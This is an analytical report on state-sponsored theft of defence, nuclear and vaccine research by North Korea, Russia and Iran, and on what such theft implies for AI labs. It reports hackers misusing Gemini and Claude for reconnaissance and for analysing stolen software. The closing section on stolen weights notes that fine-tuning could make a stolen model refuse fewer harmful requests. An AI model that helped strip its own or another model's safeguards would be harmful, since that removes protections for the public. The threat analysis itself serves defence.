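ESET thought the hackers were at least partly after drone designs and manufacturing know-how. The malware included a file called "DroneEXEHijackingLoader.dll", and North Korea was reportedly building a factory to mass-produce drones. One of the companies also supplied parts for advanced unmanned helicopters, which North Korea was trying to develop. North Korea's two best-known large drones closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, so the country clearly copies foreign designs, though an outward resemblance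 does not show that anyone stole the plans.

Another plausible explanation is that North Korean commanders wanted to know more about the weapons their soldiers were facing. The three companies made kinds of equipment that Ukraine was using, and North Korean soldiers were then fighting for Russia in the Kursk region. ESET acknowledged that it could only guess which information the hackers wanted, and it did not report that they had taken any.

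Still, this is the best sign in the defence record that the hackers change targets when the regime's priorities change. Submarines and missiles have been priorities for decades, so an attack on a company that makes them is little evidence of this. North Korea has also been interested in drones for more than ten years, but the war in Ukraine seems to have greatly increased that interest.

### Using AI to profile staff

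Fake recruitment takes a lot of work, from researching the targets to writing to them in convincing English. AI can now do much of this.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a North Korean group used Google's AI model Gemini in late 2025 to collect public information and profile valuable targets. Google calls the group UNC2970, and its activity overlaps with Dream Job. The group researched major defence and cyber security companies, and mapped specific technical jobs and their salaries. With that information, a fake recruiter can offer an engineer a job that suits their experience, at an attractive but believable salary.

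Google disabled the group's accounts. It did not link the research to any particular break-in, and it acknowledged that such searches look a lot like ordinary professional research. A real recruiter would ask many of the same questions. The group could move to another company's model, or to one it runs on its own computers, where no AI company would see what it was doing.

More recent findings suggest that this use of AI has grown. In October, Microsoft Threat Intelligence (2026) found in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though to varying degrees. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to impersonate recruiters and analyse stolen information, among other things. Help with analysis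 could matter more than better fake job offers, because it would take people a very long time to find the useful parts of the three terabytes of files stolen from Oregon.

*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The attacks show that North Korean hackers are getting better at using AI, but they are not evidence of what the hackers want from defence companies.

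North Koreans also apply for jobs themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that in late 2024 one IT worker used at least 12 false identities to look for work in Europe and the United States, and particularly sought defence and government jobs in Europe. The worker used some of these identities as references for others. Such workers mostly earn wages for the regime, so an application to a defence company doesn't prove that the applicant wanted its secrets. But anyone hired would have had a legitimate account and would not have needed to break in.

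Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* identifies hiring and employees' personal email accounts as recurring weak points, because an employer's security software often cannot monitor them. AI labs probably have the same weak points, and many of their engineers publicly list their skills and employers.

### A Russian missile maker

North Korea has hacked friendly countries as well as enemies. In August 2023 Reuters reported that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a company near Moscow that designs missiles, including hypersonic ones. They got in around the end of 2021 and stayed until May 2022, when the company's IT staff noticed them. During that time Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea was one of only four countries to side with Russia in a United Nations vote on the invasion.

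Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had taken any data. The American security company SentinelOne, which discovered the intrusion, found signs of two North Korean groups. One had compromised an email server, and the other had installed a back door that researchers associate with Lazarus. SentinelOne could not tell whether the groups were working together or had each been told to attack the target because of its importance.

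The case became public by accident, when an employee investigating the break-in apparently uploaded the company's internal emails to a service that security researchers use. Neither government had any reason to publicise the break-in, so it would probably have stayed secret otherwise. Similar cases may be missing from the public record, which depends heavily on American, European and South Korean victims.

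Russia and North Korea were friendly at the time of the break-in, but they did not become formal allies until they signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. The hacking continued as they grew closer. Microsoft reported that Cerium, which had posed as the WHO in 2020, broke into a Russian aerospace research institute in March 2023. North Korean hackers also stole from the energy company in Shenzhen, even though China is North Korea's main trading partner. A company therefore gets little protection from its government's good relations with North Korea.

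### A nuclear institute and a shipyard

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute is South Korea's main centre for nuclear research. Hackers got into its network in May 2021 through a flaw in its remote-access system. Ha Tae-keung, the lawmaker who made the claim about Pfizer, disclosed the breach that June and blamed Kimsuky, because the group had used some of the same internet addresses before.

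This claim held up better than the one about Pfizer. The institute first denied a breach, then admitted it and apologised. The NIS later told lawmakers that the hackers, who were probably North Korean, had access for about 12 days but obtained no core technology. The losses therefore appear modest, though both the institute and the NIS had reasons to play them down.

The attack on the nuclear institute also happened during the year when Kimsuky was targeting health and drug companies. If Kimsuky was behind it, the group kept up its usual work that year, which supports the view that it was only partly retasked.

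The losses were much greater at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which built submarines and warships for the South Korean navy. Hackers broke into the company in April 2016. In October 2017, a South Korean lawmaker, Kyung Dae-soo, revealed that they had taken about 40,000 documents, including around 60 classified ones, and that these probably included warship blueprints. Kyung said the defence ministry's investigators had blamed North Korea, partly because the methods resembled those of earlier North Korean attacks.

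North Korean hackers also targeted aircraft makers. In June 2016 South Korean police announced that the hackers had taken more than 40,000 defence-related documents from companies in two large business groups, including designs for the wings of the F-15 fighter. The operation began in 2014 and went undetected until February 2016. Both thefts happened years before Kim's 2021 announcement, which is further evidence that his plan did not create the demand for this kind of information.

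### Comparison with the vaccine cases

These cases are better evidence of sustained research theft than the attacks on vaccine developers because they span a much longer period, from the first known Andariel operations in 2009 to the attack on the Italian aerospace company in 2025. The surge of attacks on vaccine research lasted roughly a year, though Andariel's interest in drug companies lasted longer. Part of the difference is that North Korea always needs weapons but needed a vaccine only temporarily, so the short vaccine campaign doesn't show that the regime cared little about getting one at the time.

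The hackers are known to have taken more in the defence cases than in the vaccine cases, and this difference is harder to explain away. For the defence thefts, there are figures for individual victims and descriptions of the files. For the vaccine attacks, even Kaspersky's description of a breach does not establish that the hackers reached any research. Some of the difference may be visibility bias, because the FBI and NASA investigated the defence thefts for years and had a criminal case to prepare, whereas most of the vaccine developers had little to gain from publishing details. But several developers said that they had blocked the attacks, and some of those statements are probably true.

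The stolen defence and nuclear research is also easier to link to something North Korea was making. The country has weapons factories, engineers and a long history of copying foreign equipment, so it has an obvious use for a stolen torpedo design, whether or not such designs have improved its weapons. Nobody has identified a North Korean vaccine factory that was ready to use Pfizer's or AstraZeneca's research, which is partly why the motive for the vaccine attacks is so hard to establish. There are fewer plausible motives for stealing research on uranium enrichment and torpedoes.

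Luke McNamara of Google told Help Net Security in *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that hacking campaigns against defence companies often aim to steal research but can also prepare access for later use. Some of the material from the American air bases, such as passwords and staff details, would be more useful for further hacking than for designing a weapon.

The defence cases show that North Korea will steal research for many years to supply a domestic programme, though the vaccine cases are still the better guide to how quickly it would turn to a new technology. If North Korea sees AI as it saw vaccines, AI labs might face an intense campaign that fades once the need passes. The attacks would probably continue for as long as North Korea had a serious AI programme of its own to supply.

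## Russian and Iranian theft of defence research

Russia and Iran have also been stealing foreign defence research for years. North Korea seems mainly to want designs it can build from. Russian hackers also look for information on their enemies' plans and how they use their equipment. Iran's known thefts cover fewer subjects.

### Two years of break-ins at American contractors

On 16 February 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FBI, the NSA and CISA warned about Russian attacks on "cleared" defence contractors, which are companies permitted to handle classified information. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022) dates the attacks from at least January 2020. The victims included companies working for the US army, navy, air force, Space Force and intelligence programmes.

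The companies worked on combat and communications systems, surveillance and targeting, weapons and missiles, vehicles and aircraft, and software and data analysis. These fields cover so much of what armed forces buy that they give little idea of what the hackers wanted most.

In some networks the hackers kept their access for at least six months and repeatedly copied emails and files. In 2021 they took hundreds of one company's documents about its products, its relationships with other countries, and internal staff and legal matters.

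The agencies said the stolen information was unclassified, but some of it was subject to export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad. Emails between contractors and officials could also reveal a programme's technical progress and funding, even when the contract was public. The agencies said the hackers had gained significant insight into when the United States would develop and deploy new weapons.

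The agencies suggested that Russia could use this information to adjust its own military plans, speed up its own technology, learn about American intentions, or identify people to recruit as spies. Of these, only speeding up its technology involves copying anything. The agencies inferred these uses from the stolen files and did not report what Russia had done with the files. But the files on staff and legal matters do suggest that the hackers wanted more than designs, since such files might be very useful for recruiting spies but would be of little use to an engineer.

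The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in an indictment of an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that information on American defence and nuclear energy technology would also be "particularly valuable" to Russian influence operations in the United States. This too is a judgement about what Russia could do with the information.

The hackers got in by guessing passwords, spear phishing and exploiting known software flaws, much as other Russian hackers did at vaccine developers. In one case they used an administrator's account to change the settings of an existing application so it could read all of a company's internal web pages and mailboxes. Some break-ins involved no malware. When companies reset the passwords of individual stolen accounts, the hackers switched to other accounts, which helps to explain how they stayed so long.

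CISA and its partners did not say which Russian service was spying on the defence companies. The attacks continued throughout 2020, despite the pandemic.

### Battlefield technology after the invasion

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a consistent effort to attack organisations whose technology, especially drones, was used in the war in Ukraine. Russian hackers targeted the manufacturers directly and imitated their products to deceive soldiers.

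The Hacker News (2026) lists several examples. A Russian group that Google calls UNC6096 used WhatsApp to send malware disguised as material about Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. On Android phones, the malware collected files and possibly encrypted data from military apps. A suspected Russian group, UNC5114, disguised spyware as an update to Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat control system. Another group, UNC5125, used an online questionnaire to gather information on prospective drone operators. It also spread spyware through a website that imitated a Ukrainian military AI company, but this was not an attack on the company itself.

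These operations only loosely count as "theft of defence research". A soldier's phone is unlikely to contain a drone's blueprints, but it may show where a unit is or how it uses its drones. Some of this information goes out of date within hours. Armies have always wanted such information about their enemies, whether or not they wanted to copy the equipment.

Attacks on manufacturers are harder to interpret because they can have several aims. SC Media's *Google warns of cyber siege on defense companies* lists stealing research, disrupting production and learning about new battlefield systems, and a break-in at a drone factory could serve all three.

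The war seems to have changed what Russian hackers look for, but comparing the two reports makes the change look bigger than it was. The 2022 advisory covered only American contractors, while Google's report covered the defence industry worldwide and made the war one of its main themes. The American agencies expected the attacks on contractors to continue, and there is no public sign that they stopped.

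ColdRiver, a Russian group with a history of targeting defence contractors, is still breaking into American organisations. American authorities link the group to the FSB. In late 2025 it took over an administrator's account at one organisation, according to *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026). The hackers downloaded the organisation's entire cloud drive and staff directories, stayed for several months, and used the stolen data to help compromise a second organisation.

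### The theft of a drone's vision software

There is also good evidence that Russia wants to know how foreign equipment works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a campaign by hackers who used the company's AI model Claude. Anthropic said the activity was consistent with public reporting on APT29, the SVR group that sought vaccine research in 2020. This is more cautious than a government's attribution usually is.

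The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). Many were ministries, embassies and think tanks, which the SVR has long spied on. But the hackers also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and attacked a military drone manufacturer. They stole a complete software development kit (the code and tools for building on a product) for a system that lets drones interpret what their cameras see.

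They then spent several days studying the kit. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that they used Claude to work out the product's architecture, its parts list and which suppliers it depended on. They also found details of a product the company had not yet announced.

The public rarely learns about this stage of an operation. It learned about this one only because the hackers used Anthropic's own model to analyse the kit.

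Even so, the purpose of the analysis is unclear. The list of parts would help a Russian factory copy the system, which is plausible because Russia makes enough drones to use it. Knowing how the system worked could also help the Russian army confuse or disable it, and the information on suppliers would show whose deliveries to disrupt. Anthropic found that the hackers were particularly interested in software for drone control and AI vision. This is therefore a suspected Russian theft of AI technology, although the software was a specialised component, very different from a frontier model.

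The hackers also targeted hotel guests. They broke into at least three companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' internet traffic through their own servers and tried to infect the guests' phones and computers. According to The Insider, the hackers were especially interested in people connected to Ukraine, including employees of drone manufacturers. An engineer whose office network is well protected may have much less protection in a hotel.

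### Surveillance of a Silicon Valley company's staff

Russia may also have sent someone to follow such employees in person. According to Quinn (2026), in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, a federal grand jury indicted a Russian, Igor D'iu, on 17 November 2026 for allegedly acting as a Russian agent. The indictment did not name the company whose employees he allegedly watched, but described it as a large, publicly traded technology and defence business whose software Ukraine was using. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, understood this to be Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armed forces and other customers.

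Prosecutors allege that D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram. He flew from Turkey to Mexico in June 2026 and crossed the American border illegally. His handlers told him to go to a coffee shop near the company's office in Palo Alto, identify employees and photograph their laptop screens (Miller, 2026, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*).

He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely, to "collect data from any Company employees in range". These assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once, he left the laptop somewhere in the middle of the night and collected it later. The court filings do not show whether the equipment captured any data.

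Other tasks had little to do with computers. The handlers sent D'iu files on employees, including an executive, that listed their relatives, home addresses, careers, and "strengths and weaknesses". He posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on employees' doors to check who lived there. On 3 September he allegedly followed an employee for nearly 30 miles, running a red light as she tried to get away. She called the police, and he later told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

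The handlers' goal isn't obvious. The Wi-Fi equipment suggests that they wanted data or a way into the company's network. The notes on employees' strengths and weaknesses would be useful for recruiting them, one of the purposes the American agencies had suggested in 2022. Officials emphasised harassment and intimidation. The car chase fits that explanation better than the others, because a person who notices a spy will be more careful afterwards, though D'iu may just have been bad at following people unnoticed.

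D'iu told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland", and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine. If that is true, Russia was interested in the company because of its role in the war. Nothing in the public allegations suggests that Russia wanted to build its own version of the software, although a photograph of the right screen could have helped it do so.

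No court has tested these allegations. The evidence of what D'iu did seems fairly strong, since at his home FBI agents found the Wi-Fi equipment, forged documents and files on employees. The evidence of who gave the orders is weaker. The FBI says the Russian government directed and paid him, but press accounts of the case do not name an intelligence service.

The case shows that a state can cheaply add physical surveillance to hacking. D'iu received three payments of $15,000 in cash. He rented a car with his own driving licence and searched for employees' addresses from accounts in his own name. The FBI said the case was consistent with Russia's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". Unlike the alleged officers whom the Netherlands expelled in 2018, a recruit like this is little loss to the intelligence service if the police catch him. A more careful agent might never have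 come to public attention. AI labs, many of which are in the same region, could face similar surveillance.

### Iranian attacks on aerospace and satellite companies

Some Iranian hackers plainly wanted technical data, although those who attacked Gilead and the WHO showed little clear interest in it. On 17 September 2020 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three Iranians with hacking aerospace and satellite companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *State-Sponsored Iranian Hackers Indicted for Computer Intrusions at U.S. Satellite Companies* says they sought commercial information, intellectual property and personal data. They allegedly worked for the Revolutionary Guards, and one of them, Said Pourkarim Arabi, was a member.

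The campaign ran from about July 2015 until at least February 2019, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Three Iranians charged for attacks on US aerospace and satellite companies*. The hackers posed as academics or company representatives to trick employees into downloading malware. Satter's *U.S. Charges Three Iranians over Satellite Tech Firm Hacking* (2020) reports that they planned to target 1,800 accounts in the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. This figure indicates the scale of their plans but doesn't show how many accounts they broke into.

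Iran had an obvious use for this technology. Satellite launch rockets have a lot in common with long-range missiles, and sanctions make it hard for Iran to buy parts and expertise abroad. The Revolutionary Guards, who allegedly directed the hackers, have their own missile and space programmes and put a military satellite into orbit in April 2020, so they could have used the stolen designs themselves.

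But satellite companies also hold images and carry communications, which the hackers may have wanted. The personal data could have helped them phish more people or monitor individuals. The FBI's *IRGC-Associated Cyber Operations Against US Company Networks* adds that the group also attacked international government organisations, which suggests that its task went beyond copying technology.

More recent Iranian campaigns resemble North Korea's fake job offers. The Hacker News describes how a group called UNC1549, or Nimbus Manticore, has targeted aerospace, aviation and defence companies in the Middle East, using job offers to trick people into running malware or giving up their passwords. Another Iranian group, UNC6446, hid malware in CV-writing and personality-test programs aimed at people in aerospace and defence in the United States and the Middle East.

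Iranian hackers were deceiving aerospace staff in 2015, and Google was still reporting similar operations in 2026. Iran's interest in aerospace research looks lasting, unlike its brief interest in Gilead. It also fits what Iran makes, since this research can help with missiles and drones as well as satellites.

Iran's other main targets are its opponents. In another case from the same week of September 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice accused Iranian hackers of stealing information on human rights activists and opposition leaders. Those hackers also sold some stolen data on the black market for their own profit, so a theft by state hackers does not always reflect what the state wants.

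Iran's search for defence research therefore appears narrower than Russia's, which extended to software, logistics and the timing of American weapons programmes. Some of the difference may come from the sources, since the American advisory on Russia covered many break-ins over two years, while the indictment covered three men. Hackers with few targets will look specialised. Iran may have other groups with other interests, but there is little sign in the known cases that it collects foreign technology that it has no immediate use for.

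## Whether stolen research helps the state that steals it

Using stolen research on a weapon or a vaccine usually takes skilled staff, equipment and a lot of trial and error, so stealing it may change very little. But East Germany, whose spies left the best surviving archive of industrial espionage, seems to have benefited a lot. How much a state gains probably depends on how close it already is to being able to do the work itself.

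### Knowledge that documents leave out

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside information comes largely from what it already knows. Companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, and manufacturing experience helps too. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students without that experience.

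Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may never become good at it, which is discouraging for a state that hopes to enter a new field by stealing research. They also described "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to the firm's researchers. An intelligence service can do this for a country's laboratories, but even a good gatekeeper achieves little if the researchers lack the background to understand the material.

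Tacit knowledge never gets into a file. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who say it may be impossible to put into words. They interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a study that MacKenzie included in *Knowing Machines*. The designers relied on elaborate computer programs but said it took experience to know when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and given up. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the designers were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much their work depended on experience.

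In the second half of 1945, Soviet scientists received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. They decided to copy it, which took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Much of the difficulty was in the engineering, such as casting large blocks of explosive evenly and detonating all the charges at the same moment.

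The four years overstate how hard it is to copy a design, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry to supply the plutonium. Fuchs's documents also gave the Soviet team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The first tests by the other countries in MacKenzie's study all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is nearly impossible to recreate. North Korea's first test, in 2006, came after the study and was much weaker than planned.

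Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly sped up its programme.

He also points out that people can build tacit knowledge into equipment. In the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to use it. A thief who took the early instructions would also have needed the technician's skill, which the machine now provides.

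### Whether complex weapons can still be copied

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. It compares two attempts to catch up with a leading power. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China today is struggling to build jet fighters that match American ones, even though spies can now steal far more information than they could then.

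Their explanation is that small faults matter much more in a modern weapon. In War on the Rocks, they write that extremely minor imperfections can make a whole system fail or leave an aircraft vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. Makers find these faults through years of testing. A thief with the final drawings may not know which details the makers struggled with, or why.

In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli discuss the political scientist Robert Farley's objection that China may be behind the United States in stealth technology but is ahead of everyone else. If theft helped China reach that position, it was hardly a failure. But China has also spent heavily on its own research, so its rank does not show how much theft helped.

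A bigger difficulty is that the argument sets a very high standard. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019) summarises its conclusion as that China cannot steal its way to the top. North Korea isn't trying to get to the top. A North Korean torpedo could be much worse than an American one and still much better than the torpedo it replaced.

### What East Germany gained

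To find out whether theft helped a country, researchers need to know what it stole and how its industries performed afterwards. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, could study this for East Germany because a database from the Stasi's foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

The working paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes a Stasi database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West. Stasi staff recorded the date, source and keywords for each item and passed the material to state companies and research institutes that might want it. Companies could also place orders. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and several sources delivered relevant material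 in 1988. There is no comparable public record of what happened to the files that Russian, North Korean or Iranian hackers took.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industries. They then checked whether the productivity gap between East and West Germany shrank more in industries that had recently received more stolen information. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They controlled for each industry's initial gap and its patent applications, a rough measure of its own research.

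The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. To account for this, the two economists looked at information from informants who were already active in 1970, before the government's later priorities could have affected where they worked. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, probably often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave a somewhat larger estimated benefit than the main analysis. The economists also found no clear relationship between the stolen information and productivity in 18 other developed countries, which had not received it.

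A study of East German industrial espionage concluded that without it, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The study's 2017 version implied a loss of only about 6%, less than half the later estimate, so it is much safer to conclude that espionage helped than to say by how much.

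The benefit was also very uneven. Most of it came from a small number of high-quality items. Industries already close to the Western level gained the most, and in the 2017 version the effect in the quarter of cases furthest behind was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict. Oddly, items the Stasi rated as low in value seemed to help while those it rated "valuable" did not, so either the ratings or the estimates for separate categories are unreliable.

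Espionage seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patent counts may exaggerate the effect, since a company can't easily patent something it has copied, but the finding fits the history of East German electronics. About 100,000 of the stolen items concerned that industry, far more than any other, yet it fell further behind West Germany's. West German productivity in electronics was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. An earlier estimate by Glitz and Meyersson put the 1989 figure at 562% had there been no espionage. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson calling espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

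Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany had a planned economy, faced extensive trade embargoes and relied on an older kind of spying, but suggests that the findings may still apply to centralised states such as China and Russia. North Korea resembles East Germany in some ways, since it is also under embargo and its government can direct stolen files to state factories. But East Germany was among the most advanced economies in the communist bloc, and its engineers could read West German documents in their own language. North Korea is much further behind in most industries, and East Germany gained least in the industries where it was far behind.

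These results can be reconciled with Gilli and Gilli's, because East Germany did better than it would have done without theft but never caught up. For North Korea, Russia and Iran, the improvement matters more than the failure to catch up, because even a modest improvement in a missile can be dangerous.

A victim's losses are a poor measure of how much the thief gained. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) compiles 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, and China benefited in 80% of them. Revenue and research spending at the victims fell by about 40% within five years, with no such fall at firms where the espionage had failed. American exports in the affected industries also dropped, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China's share of the world market had grown as a result. They are less sure of the industry results, because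 Chinese exports rose even where espionage had failed. Export figures would also not capture a stolen design used in a Chinese weapon or in a product made for the Chinese market.

### Sputnik V and the Oxford vaccine

Russia registered its vaccine Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, before completing large trials and less than a month after Britain, Canada and the United States had accused Russian hackers of targeting vaccine research. In October 2021 the British newspaper *The Sun* reported that the security services had told ministers they had proof that a Russian agent stole the design of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine and that Russia used it to make Sputnik V. Other reports suggested that the agent took the design in person, in which case it wasn't hacked. The British government did not publicly confirm the story, the Russian fund that marketed Sputnik V denied it, and nobody has published the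 supposed proof.

The two vaccines do work in a similar way. Each uses a harmless adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, to carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein into the body's cells. But Oxford's vaccine uses a chimpanzee adenovirus for both doses, while Sputnik V uses two human adenoviruses, Ad26 for the first dose and Ad5 for the second. Sputnik V is closer to a combination of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses Ad26, and the vaccine from the Chinese company CanSino, which uses Ad5.

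The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which developed Sputnik V, already had plenty of relevant experience. It had used the adenovirus Ad5 in an Ebola vaccine that Russia registered in 2015, and it had been working on an adenovirus vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. Once the genome of the new virus was public, Gamaleya could put a new gene into a carrier it already knew how to use. Oxford was quick for much the same reason, having already made a MERS vaccine with its chimpanzee adenovirus.

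So the claim that Russia copied Sputnik V from AstraZeneca is very probably wrong. Russia could still have stolen something useful, such as early trial results or advice on growing the virus in large tanks, and Gamaleya had the expertise to understand it. But in 2021 Russia's manufacturers struggled to produce enough of the second dose, and several countries that had ordered it faced long delays. If Russia had AstraZeneca's production methods, they did not solve this problem, perhaps because a process developed for one virus needs a lot of adjustment for another.

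### Vaccines in Iran and North Korea

Iran developed several vaccines, and none has a known link to stolen research. The best known, COVIran Barekat, is made from whole, killed coronavirus, which is one of the oldest ways of making a vaccine. Iran authorised it in June 2021. An organisation under the defence ministry made another vaccine of this type. Iran also worked openly with foreign partners, producing one vaccine with a Cuban institute and another with an Australian company, but most of the doses Iranians received came from the Chinese manufacturer Sinopharm.

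Iran's work on COVID-19 vaccines would not have required secrets from the organisations that Iranian hackers are known to have targeted. These include Gilead, which makes drugs, and the WHO, which does not make vaccines. Iran could have used stolen information in ways that left no trace in the final product, for example to plan a trial, but it had enough scientists and vaccine factories to develop and produce its vaccines without theft.

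North Korea said in July 2020 that it was developing a vaccine. It has never published trial results, and there is no sign that it widely used a vaccine of its own. In May 2022, when it first admitted an outbreak, it was one of only two countries without a vaccination programme. The doses it later gave its people apparently came from China.

That was at least 20 months after North Korea's hackers began targeting vaccine developers. The hackers may have obtained nothing useful, or the country may have lacked the factories and staff to use what they took. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the campaign did not give North Korea a vaccine when it needed one.

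### Stolen designs in North Korean weapons

There is a better case that theft has helped North Korea's weapons programmes, but most of the evidence isn't public. Michael Barnhart of Mandiant attributed many recent military advances directly to Andariel's espionage, and he may have seen intelligence that supports this. To confirm it, outsiders would need to find a distinctive feature of a stolen design in a North Korean weapon and rule out other ways North Korea could have got it. Nobody has publicly done this for any of the thefts in the American indictment.

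North Korea's large drones look like American ones, but its engineers could have copied the outlines from photographs. In early 2024 the research group Conflict Armament Research found more than 290 foreign electronic components in the remains of a North Korean missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. The components suggest that North Korea is good at buying parts despite sanctions, which is a different skill from stealing designs.

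The timing sometimes suggests that a theft did not produce an advance. The Russian missile company NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which North Korean hackers entered around the end of 2021, has experience sealing liquid fuel into missiles at the factory so that they can be launched sooner. In September 2021, apparently before the break-in, North Korea announced that it had introduced a similar method. The hack may have helped North Korea improve the method, but it probably wasn't the source. Markus Schiller, a German missile expert, told Reuters that plans would not help much in building such weapons, because building them takes a lot more than drawings.

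If the East German findings apply, stolen research would help North Korea most in the fields it already knows well. It has been building artillery and missiles for decades, so its engineers could probably make good use of a better casting method or a list of materials. They have much less experience with satellites and advanced drones. Small improvements to artillery and missiles would be valuable, but also the hardest for outsiders to notice.

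### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

An AI lab's model weights are more like the PCR machine than like Fuchs's diagram. The lab's engineers may have needed years of experience to train the model, but the weights contain the result of that experience. A thief can run them without understanding how the lab produced them or why they work.

The thief would still need some skill to use the weights. They need software that matches the model's structure, and if the hackers did not steal it, engineers would have to write or adapt it. Free programs for running openly released models would give them a good start. Further training could adapt the model to a new language or make it refuse fewer harmful requests, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A small team of competent engineers could probably do all this, and Russia, Iran and North Korea each have such engineers.

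Stolen code and training methods are more like weapon designs. To benefit from them, a state needs suitable training data, a very large number of chips and engineers who can tell which parts matter. The lab's engineers also have to decide what to do when a long training run starts to go wrong, and they may not write down their reasons. A state without their experience would have to repeat many of the lab's experiments, as Khariton's team had to repeat the Americans'.

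Such information could be more useful than the weights to a country with its own AI developers, though, because it could also help them build later models. Some methods are also easy to explain. If a lab has spent months finding that one approach works and ten others do not, a single internal message could save a rival most of that effort. Russia is better able to use such information than Iran or North Korea, since the Russian companies Sber and Yandex already train their own language models.

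AI may also make stolen research easier to use. The suspected Russian hackers who stole software from a drone manufacturer used Claude to work out the software's structure, which would once have needed a specialist. AI could partly make up for a shortage of expertise, but it can't provide a factory or the practical knowledge gained from running a process.

### The computers needed to run a stolen model

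A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Prosecutors say that Andariel stole more than three terabytes from a single defence contractor in Oregon, so the size of such a model alone would not have been an obstacle.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit into the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has 80 gigabytes.

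| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1 trillion × 1 byte | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Fewest chips that can hold them | 1,000 ÷ 80, rounded up | 13 |
| Practical minimum | Two standard servers with 8 chips each | 16 chips, 1,280 gigabytes |
| Time to train a similar model on those 16 chips | 6 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second | About 30 years |

The 280 gigabytes left over on the 16 chips would hold the text that the model is working on. The training time assumes that the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, and learns from 20 trillion tokens. It also assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. On these assumptions, 10,000 chips could train the model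 in about 17 days.

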